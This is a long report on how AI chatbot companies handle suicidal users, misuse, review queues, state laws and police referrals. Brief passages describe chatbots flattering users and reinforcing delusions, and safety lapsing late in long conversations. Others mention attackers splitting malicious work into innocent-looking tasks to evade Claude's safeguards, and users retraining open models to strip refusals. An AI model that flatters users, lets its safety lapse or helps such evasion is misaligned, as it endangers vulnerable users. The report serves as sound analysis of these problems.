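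A company can also route the conversation to a more careful model. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By October it had changed where it sent these conversations for many users. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that if the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, the conversation would go to GPT-5 Instant, which could give a helpful reply sooner. The change is defensible because speed matters to someone in distress, but it gives up some of the consistency that originally justified routing. Routing also can't help if the classifier misses the conversation.

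Break reminders cost little to implement. They suit dependence better than an acute crisis, which can develop within minutes. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement lists them among the company's changes but gives no separate result for them, so it offers little evidence that they work.

Ending the chat is hard to justify when the user may be suicidal, because it can leave them alone at the worst moment. Anthropic lets Claude end some conversations, but ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* reports that the company regards this as an extreme measure for rare cases and developed it out of concern for the model's possible welfare. OpenAI's plan to end chats with users who fixate on violence addresses a different danger, because it may protect other people. The choice is less clear when a user is delusional, since ending the chat may be better than another agreeable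 reply, but a suspicious user could take the sudden silence as confirmation of the delusion.

Connecting the user to a person addresses the main weakness of every other option, which is that no one else learns of the crisis. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Claude* (2026) found that users in crisis could call or text 988, the US crisis line, directly from Claude. OpenAI can also notify parents or a trusted contact, although Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to set up the contact feature.

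### Why safeguards weaken in long chats

Zeff reported that OpenAI had acknowledged, before its October 2025 announcement, that its safeguards were less effective in long conversations. A model might offer a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, much later in the same chat, give an answer it would have refused to give at the start.

Anthropic's tests suggest that a language model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so one bad answer makes the next more likely. The software around the model can add to the problem. If a companion app sends the model only a summary of recent messages and some retrieved memories, as Portola's does, a warning from last week may be left out.

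Anthropic published three sets of scores for suicide and self-harm, each giving the share of appropriate responses:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation partway through | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 looked almost as safe as its successors on single messages, but it responded inappropriately in 44% of multi-turn scenarios. The drop is partly due to broader criteria, because the multi-turn test also expects the model to ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing. The last row shows whether a model can recover from a poor start. For this test, Anthropic used conversations that users had shared from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled them badly.

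The models recovered much less often when the problem was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of older conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These figures probably overstate the failures, since Anthropic didn't choose the conversations for having gone wrong and some may have needed no correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive, and says it reduced pushback in Opus. A company that makes its chatbot warmer may therefore make it worse at contradicting a delusion.

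In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In May 2026, it introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI reported that its May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave either 40% or 10% of responses unsafe. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and these can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in a later chat.

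OpenAI reported further significant gains for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on every set of self-harm conversations it tested. In these conversations, typically no single message reveals the user's intent. With protections for under-18s switched on, Astra also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm and emotional reliance, though its largest gains were in other categories. OpenAI deliberately used hard cases in these tests, as it did in its jailbreak tests.

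### Testing from outside the company

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured sycophancy, escalation and the reinforcement of delusions turn by turn in long chatbot conversations, using both the API and the ordinary chat interface. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 showed less of all three than ChatGPT-4o, which supports OpenAI's claim to have improved, but even the updated models still showed substantial levels of bad behavior. Results also differed widely between the API and the chat interface. Most automated testing uses the API, so a company that relies on it may not be measuring what its customers experience. The companies' own scores are limited in a similar way, because Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, and OpenAI runs many of its tests without the safeguards around the model.

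Another team tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on scenarios whose urgency physicians had judged. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the prompt to contact 988 sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. Across all medical topics, the service also underestimated the urgency of more than half the scenarios that physicians thought needed emergency care. OpenAI may have changed the service since the study. But if it scores some dangerous cases as less risky than safer ones, changing the threshold won't be enough to fix the alerts.

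Common Sense Media tested Claude in March 2026 through its app and website, on free and paid accounts, with memory and web search on and off. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and maintained that response when they pushed back or changed the subject. Common Sense Media still advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support, because a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group gave ChatGPT for Teens that rating in October 2026 after finding failures in five areas. These ratings show what a determined tester can find, which helps in judging whether a failure was foreseeable, but they don't measure how often failures occur.

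A company can check whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation by asking the same risky question at different points, for example in the 1st, 10th, 50th and 200th messages. The test should be run once with small talk in between, to measure the effect of length alone, and once with signs of distress, to see whether they change the model's answer. Some conversations should start from a bad reply, as in Anthropic's recovery test. Others should have a harmless version, such as a novelist working on a scene, to measure over-caution. The company should test the finished product with memory on and have clinicians check a sample of the automated grades.

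It should also grade every reply, because length raises the risk even for a model that doesn't weaken. If each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A model weakens if its 1% failure rate rises as the chat goes on. Testers can detect this only by measuring the failure rate at each point in the chat. A model that weakens may need shorter sessions or another safety instruction partway through, while one with a steady 1% failure rate needs better replies throughout.

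### What state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do. The bill's duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in California. For the Tolan app, the operator appears to be Portola rather than OpenAI.

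An operator may not let the chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

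SB 243 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention long conversations. An operator with a published protocol could argue that one bad reply is not a violation, while a claimant could answer that a protocol that failed to produce a referral was not really in operation. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year their protocols and how many crisis referrals they issued. That count will rise with false positives as well as real crises, and it won't include the cases a classifier missed. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers replaced them with self-reporting and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

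Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that claimants need not prove a financial loss and that damages could add up over repeated interactions. The law also leaves other legal claims intact, so complying with it doesn't by itself defeat a negligence suit.

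Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* that both go beyond California's 2025 law by regulating design and features that encourage people to keep using the chatbot. Washington, like California, defines companion chatbots by capability, while Oregon uses a narrower definition based on behaviour. Both require crisis protocols and let individuals sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), and Oregon sets damages at $1,000 per violation. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's law also requires the service to interrupt the conversation with a crisis referral when it detects suicidal thoughts.

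Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 1, 2026. Nebraska's broader Conversational AI Safety Act takes effect a year later. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill restricting chatbots that discuss mental health with children and sent it to the governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

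California's second law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and it is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI over his death. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start on July 1. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's crisis protocol but deletes that law's special duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so neither law appears to require break reminders for children from January through June 2027.

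From July, an operator that admits children must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line if it determines that the child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, flattering them excessively or discouraging them from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. By default, a session may last no more than an hour. A session could end during a crisis, so operators would be wise to keep the crisis line accessible after the chat closes.

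Children and parents can sue over violations of these duties, but only for actual harm, and SB 243's $1,000 minimum does not apply. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Independent audits also return, with the first due by 2029, though operators with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

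Adam's Law also addresses the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI acknowledged. It requires operators to switch off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for children. For users aged 16 and over, an operator can provide that memory by default only if it has effective guardrails, such as limits on multi-turn conversations, against the "degradation" of its safety measures. The law exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so an operator could presumably still carry a note like OpenAI's safety summaries from one chat to the next.

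## Monitoring accounts and reviewing flagged conversations

After a reply reaches the user, a company can still search its logs for people misusing the service or planning to hurt someone. Software scans the logs, scores each account over time and groups accounts that seem to belong together. The most worrying cases go into a review queue, a list of flagged conversations or accounts for a human or a second system to judge. Reviewers dismiss each case or act on it. Afterwards, the company hears appeals and looks for banned users who return.

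The main difficulty is volume, because someone also has to read all the harmless conversations that the software flags.

### Scanning logs and scoring accounts

OpenAI's scans combine classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. OpenAI (2025) also lists outside tools for finding child sexual abuse material, including a classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

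A scan finds only the kinds of harm the company has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while ChatGPT was offering to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how widespread these conversations were. Since OpenAI already had an investigations team, a critic could reasonably argue that the company could have started searching for these signs earlier.

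A single flag is weak evidence about a person. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone planning violence, and a detector flags 90% of those conversations and 0.1% of the rest. A planner's conversation is then 900 times more likely to be flagged than anyone else's, but a flag raises the chance that the user is a planner only to about 0.9%. A second flag on another day, if it were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 900 again and raise the chance to 89%.

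Flags on the same account are seldom independent, however. If the detector has flagged one chapter by a crime novelist and has a 50% chance of flagging the next, the second flag less than doubles the odds of misuse, and the chance of misuse stays below 2%. An account score should therefore give more weight to a new kind of evidence, such as questions about a real person's daily movements, than to another flag for the same thing.

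Earlier conversations can still add useful context. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which are notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another, and found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The test measured ChatGPT's replies, not reviewers' decisions, but reviewers face the same problem when the latest message looks harmless.

Anthropic tries to find misuse without having staff read large numbers of chats. Besides the summaries described earlier, its *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, so analysts can study how people use Claude without opening individual conversations. The tool works well for spotting a new scam that hundreds of people have taken up, but it is much less useful for finding one person planning an attack alone, because a single case doesn't form a group. Summaries can also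 lose the wording that separates fiction from intent, so a reviewer about to close an account needs to see the original text.

### Grouping related accounts

Organised abusers often spread their work over several accounts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. OpenAI said it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

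One group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, mainly asked ChatGPT to translate short comments between Urdu and English, which no sensible filter would block. According to OpenAI (2025), the comments were consistent with a "task scam", which offers victims a highly paid job and then makes them pay before they can collect their supposed earnings. In another case, from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), some of the most revealing requests were clerical. The operators asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their aim of building persistent, credible social media accounts and showed what they knew about platforms' detection systems.

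Investigators often start with one suspicious account and work outwards. OpenAI (2025) linked several accounts developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing them post evidence of their activities on Telegram. It concluded that a single operator ran multiple accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community with copied academic work on its website. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts promoting it.

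Anthropic similarly compares an account's activity with typical use, checks outside data on known threats and publishes its own threat reports. In November 2025 it reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, splitting the work into tasks that each looked innocent on their own.

Companies can link accounts through payment cards, phone numbers, devices, network addresses and near-identical prompts. But different people can share any of these. Students in one dormitory may share a network address, and colleagues may paste in the same template. A shared address should add to an account's risk score, but it shouldn't be enough for a ban.

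Threat reports are evidence of what a company can detect, but they don't show how much it misses. Nobody knows how many networks were operating, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the 40 that OpenAI disrupted. The inquiry into the task scam began with a tip from Meta, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns. OpenAI's own scans may not have picked up either operation. Some networks also do a lot of damage before a company stops them. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that one dating scam, whose accounts OpenAI had banned, was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month.

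### The arithmetic of the review queue

A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 show real planning of violence. These numbers and the error rates that follow are invented. The detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. A second check, perhaps a slower reasoning model, rereads the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones. The last column assumes a person needs five minutes to judge each conversation.

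| | Real planning | Harmless | Precision | Hours to review in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% | 8.3 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% | 8,400 |
| Kept by the second check | 855 | about 2,000 | 30% | 238 |

If a reviewer can read for six hours in a shift, reviewing all the detector's flags would take 1,400 people on duty every day, or almost 2,000 employees working five days a week. With the second check, the service needs 40 people on duty, or 56 employees. But the second check discards 45 real cases, on top of the 100 that the detector missed. A large service probably can't do without a second check, but the company should know that it is accepting those losses.

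The result depends heavily on the second check making different mistakes from the detector. A company can't estimate the 2% by testing on ordinary conversations, because the harmless conversations that reach the second check are ones the detector has already misclassified. If the second check kept 10% of them, reviewers would each day face 10,000 false flags and about 900 hours of work, and precision would fall to 8%.

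The number of real cases hardly affects the reviewers' workload. If there were only 100 real cases a day, reviewers would still receive about 2,000 false flags, and only 4% of the flags in their queue would be real cases. A company with few dangerous users may therefore still need many reviewers.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the real cases and uphold 5% of the false ones, they will act on about 770 real cases and 100 harmless ones each day. Those are respectable error rates, but they would still produce 36,500 wrongful decisions a year, and about 230 real cases a day would get no action.

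Missed cases are harder still to find. After the detector has run, about one unflagged conversation in a million is a real case, so a team checking random samples would have to read for about 83,000 hours to find one. A company can learn more by adding realistic test cases to the traffic and seeing how many reach a reviewer, and by tracing every serious case it hears about from outside to the stage that missed it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy promised a related check in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying the company will periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence (O'Leary, 2026).

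### When there are too few reviewers

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who features in the story, used to feel like she read people's diaries for a living. In 2025, OpenAI itself said it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others through specialised pipelines to "a small team" that is trained on its policies and can ban accounts.

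A small team may be adequate. Ten reviewers on duty could handle 720 five-minute cases a day, which might be enough if automated checks narrowed the queue that far without discarding many real cases. But even a small shortfall in capacity can leave a team reading warnings too late to help. If the invented service received 2,855 cases a day and its reviewers could clear 2,500, they would be more than 10,000 cases behind after a month. If they read the oldest cases first, each new case would then wait more than four days.

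Most queues therefore need ranking. A reasonable score multiplies the probability that a case is real by the harm that could follow, and moves urgent cases up. A 2% chance of an attack this weekend should come before a 60% chance of spam. A busy team may never reach the bottom of the list, so the company can set a maximum waiting time and have reviewers read a random sample of low-ranked cases to check the ranking. If it still can't keep up, it should raise the threshold for flagging openly and record why. Leaving thousands of flags unread has much the same effect on users as raising the threshold, but it also gives a claimant a record of warnings that nobody opened.

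The other remedy is hiring. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, the 56 reviewers would cost $5.6 million a year. If a proper reading took 15 minutes instead of five, the service would need about 167 reviewers, at a cost of nearly $17 million a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to argue that either sum is an impossible burden. A start-up with a hundredth of the traffic would have only about 29 cases a day, or two and a half hours of reading at five minutes each, but it would still need someone on call at night.

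Some cases need specialists, who are harder to hire than general reviewers. OpenAI has advertised for an abuse investigator with expertise in violent attacks and terrorism. The duties include urgent escalations, "especially those that are not caught by our existing tools". Speakers at a June 2026 event run by OpenAI (2026) included Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, who co-founded a research lab on digital forensics, and Albert Zhang, who works on misuse by actors in China. People with that background can follow a network across platforms, but having them clear thousands of routine flags would be wasteful.

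Tired reviewers may also start to expect false alarms, since 70% of even the narrowed queue is harmless. A company can measure this by giving the same case to two reviewers without telling either, and by mixing in cases with a known answer. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, as the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies did.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

Reviewers at OpenAI work in secure systems that limit their access to user information. They refer more serious cases for an investigation that assesses risk against structured criteria. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to immediately close the account and any others the same person holds.

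Many cases call for a milder response. A warning suits an ambiguous first offence because it barely inconveniences an innocent user, though it also alerts a determined abuser that the company has noticed. A restriction can remove a risky feature or switch on stricter refusals, as OpenAI can do with Astra for accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI may stop distributing a problematic custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user configures and shares, and let its builder fix it or appeal. It bans the builder only for egregious behaviour.

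A ban is right for someone running a scam, but when a user may be planning violence, it stops the company from monitoring them without alerting anyone who could intervene. A company that closes such an account should therefore decide separately whether to contact the police or someone close to the user.

Users can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions. An appeal works best when someone other than the original decision-maker reviews it, using the original conversation and the policy in force at the time. Users also need to know roughly what they are accused of so that innocent ones can respond, but describing the exact trigger helps abusers avoid it next time. The share of appeals that succeed is a useful measure of false positives, although it leaves out people who gave up or opened another account.

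Opening another account is easy, so a ban does little unless the company can recognise a banned user who returns. OpenAI has a system for this, but it missed a second account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI banned the person's first account in June 2025 and discovered the second only after the person's name became public. OpenAI has since promised to strengthen the system and prioritise the highest-risk offenders. To recognise returning users, it has to keep some identifying details of the people it bans, and it will sometimes mistake a relative on a shared computer for a banned user. A selfie or document check can correct such a mistake, but it requires the user to share more personal information.

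### Project Lily and quality review

AI companies have people read chats to improve their models as well as to review safety. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop anthropomorphising itself. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

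This is quality review, which is meant to improve future replies. The contractors do not need to know who wrote a prompt, and OpenAI does not show them usernames. A safety reviewer, however, may have to close an account, so the system has to link the conversation to its owner. The two kinds of review also cover different people, because a quality reviewer may read the chats of someone who has done nothing suspicious. A company with hundreds of quality reviewers could still have too few safety reviewers.

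Even when usernames are hidden, a rare illness, an employer and the name of a small town may be enough to identify someone. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that summaries from ChatGPT's memory can give reviewers further context. Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve the model, but this doesn't remove earlier eligible chats.

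Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. That could be a legal problem in Europe. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data is responsible for telling users, so OpenAI would be unwise to leave this to the contractors' employer.

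Automated review could reduce the number of conversations that people read. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that examine millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour, quote the evidence and assess the effect on the user. The judges found some faults that users did not appear to have noticed. People still have to check samples of the judges' work, because an AI judge may share the weaknesses of the model it is judging.

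Quality reviewers also need a way to report danger. A contractor who finds a credible threat while rating a reply can't look up the user, so the conversation should have a code that the safety team can trace to an account. Otherwise, the company might record only a rating of the reply's tone, even though a reviewer had read a plan for violence.

### Log retention and blind spots

A company can score accounts over time only if it keeps some record of earlier conversations. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a 30-day retention period for API data, with stricter options for some customers. Under a limit like that, a company that kept nothing else could not connect two suspicious conversations six weeks apart. Keeping the scores but deleting the text would protect users' privacy better than keeping both, but a later reviewer could not check the scores against the conversations. Anthropic's 2025 policy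 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

Keeping logs longer also increases the risk that people outside the company will read users' conversations. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations (Smith, 2025). He called this "very screwed up" and argued that conversations with an AI should be as private as conversations with a therapist. But deleting logs quickly can hurt users too, because the log may be the best evidence of what the chatbot told them.

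The most sensible compromise is to keep ordinary chats briefly and flagged ones for longer, and to record every employee who opens them. In the invented example, though, the detector wrongly flags about 100,000 chats a day, so a company that kept every flagged chat for two years would hold about 73 million harmless ones. Keeping chats that long only if the second check also flags them would cut that to about 1.5 million.

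Zero-retention contracts rule out most of this work. The developer can still run a classifier while processing a request and block the reply, but it can't read the exchange the next day or track the user's activity over several weeks. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such contracts. If the deployer keeps its own logs, it has to do the monitoring that the developer can't, and the contract should make that clear.

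Even a company with complete logs sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Sharing leads, as Meta did with OpenAI, fills some of these gaps, but it also passes on information about suspected users before anyone has proved they did anything wrong.

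Downloadable models leave a larger gap in monitoring. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one privately, so its developer receives no logs and has no account to close. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a user can weaken those refusals with further training. Someone banned from ChatGPT can also switch to such a model, and OpenAI would have no way of knowing.

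## Deciding when to alert police, parents or other outsiders

Banning a user doesn't by itself protect the people they might hurt, so a company may also need to tell someone outside the service. It can pass information about the user to the police, which is called a referral, or contact a parent or someone the user has chosen. For threats of violence, US and Canadian law mostly leaves this choice to the company.

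### What the company has to decide

Reviewers must first work out who is in danger. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to steer people who wanted to hurt themselves towards help, and sent plans to hurt others to human reviewers, who could report an imminent threat to the police. Reviewers must then judge whether the user means it and how soon they might act. A named school and a recently bought gun make a threat more credible, but some people who write such things are joking, and a threat can be serious even if the user never mentions a date.

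It also matters what the company knows about the user's identity and location, because police can't visit an email address. This can be combined with the other factors by extending the earlier rule for filter thresholds. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, M the harm the attack would do, F the harm a referral does to an innocent user, and e the chance that a referral prevents a real attack. A referral does more good than harm when

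p > F / (F + e × M).

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit. If a referral has a 10% chance of preventing the attack, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. If the company knows so little about the user that a referral has only a 1% chance of preventing the attack, the threshold rises to about 9%.

A 1% threshold could require a company to send police to 99 innocent people for each attacker, and few companies would want to do that. A company that refuses is in effect giving F a higher value, which can be reasonable because a police visit can go badly wrong. A message to a friend usually does an innocent user much less harm, so the company can send one on weaker evidence.

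The company must then choose whom to tell and how much to disclose, within the limits set by its own policies. OpenAI (2026) allows disclosure without a court order or other legal process only if the company believes in good faith that it is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. Anthropic's privacy policy also covers serious harm to property, according to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026). The person who has to approve a referral needs to be available at night and at weekends, and should record the reasons for refusing one as carefully as the reasons for making one.

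### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), one of the later lawsuits alleges that the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Citing press reports, Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered referring the account to police (*ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). Staff decided against it, and the company banned the account.

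On February 10, 2026, the user killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and apparently then herself, Q107 reported in *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, and later told them about her second account, which its checks had missed.

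Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24, and one of them complained that the company had offered no substantial new safety measures. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to the AI minister that reviewers in June 2025 had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would refer the same account if it were discovered today, and promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

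The reviewers may well have applied the old rule correctly. If so, the rule was at fault, and OpenAI was able to change it within months without new technology. The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have adopted them before the attack. But the letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that loosens its criteria should apply them to recent closed cases as well as new ones, because a user it decided not to report last summer may still be dangerous.

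### The old criterion and the new one

The new criteria do not require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. If someone writes for weeks about shooting classmates and mentions having a rifle, but never picks a day, a reviewer looking for plans for an imminent attack could reasonably find none. Under the new criteria, the reviewer can infer the danger from the conversation as a whole.

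The new criteria still require the risk to be imminent and credible, so OpenAI has changed what counts as evidence more than how much danger it requires. It is unclear how soon an attack must be expected to count as "imminent". OpenAI banned the attacker's account almost eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, yet it says it would now refer that account to police. Either the conversations suggested a nearer danger or the company reads "imminent" broadly.

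A flexible rule is also harder to apply consistently. Two reviewers can usually agree on whether a user named a date, but they may disagree about whether a bleak story is fiction or a rehearsal for real harm. OpenAI uses mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases, which should help, but it has not published how often its reviewers agree. Figures on how many more harmless users are flagged under the new criteria would also be useful.

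### What 200 referrals show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a little over two a day, from a service that had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier. The number could be low because few users plan violence, because the detectors miss most of those who do, or because the criteria are strict. OpenAI did not disclose figures for earlier quarters, which countries the referrals went to, or how many led to an arrest.

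The company did say its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200.

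The man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the replies might show that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that it encouraged the plan. A company also has an interest in leaving out replies that reflect badly on its product. It can withhold unrelated chats to protect privacy, but investigators should get both sides of the conversation that led to the referral.

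OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and updates every six months after that. It has not committed to publishing particular figures. A useful report would include how many cases reached human reviewers, how long each referral took, what the police found and which attackers the company had previously decided not to report. Readers could learn much more about the referral criteria from the last two than from a total.

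Referrals also differ from police requests, in which an officer asks the company for data. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from July to December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. An officer making an emergency request has to explain the emergency and why there is no time for legal process. No outsider asks the company for that explanation when it makes a referral, which is another reason for the company to write it down.

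### Anthropic's reports to the police

Two Anthropic referrals attracted attention in autumn 2026. In the first, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. In the second, a Florida woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged her messages, and human reviewers reported them. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

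Police records have since revealed more cases. Anthropic reported threats against its staff to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of those reports involved threats made in Claude conversations or support chats. These figures come from The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Standard. The table also draws on Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

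| Threat | Anthropic's response | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| June: Oklahoma user, angry about a refund, says he will bring a pistol to the office | Reported him after a background check found a history of violence | He kept his account and says Anthropic was right to report him |
| July 29: user says they will bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Reported the user the next day | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
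| August, a Friday afternoon: user says he has a rifle and names Amodei | Reported him the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. and banned him | He said he was joking; no arrest or charge by September 4 |
| September 26: Florida user threatens a sheriff's office | Reported her after human review | Arrest and a felony charge by September 30 |
| Reported in December: user in South Korea threatens the headquarters | Gave his messages and data to the FBI | Police visited him and found no dangerous materials |

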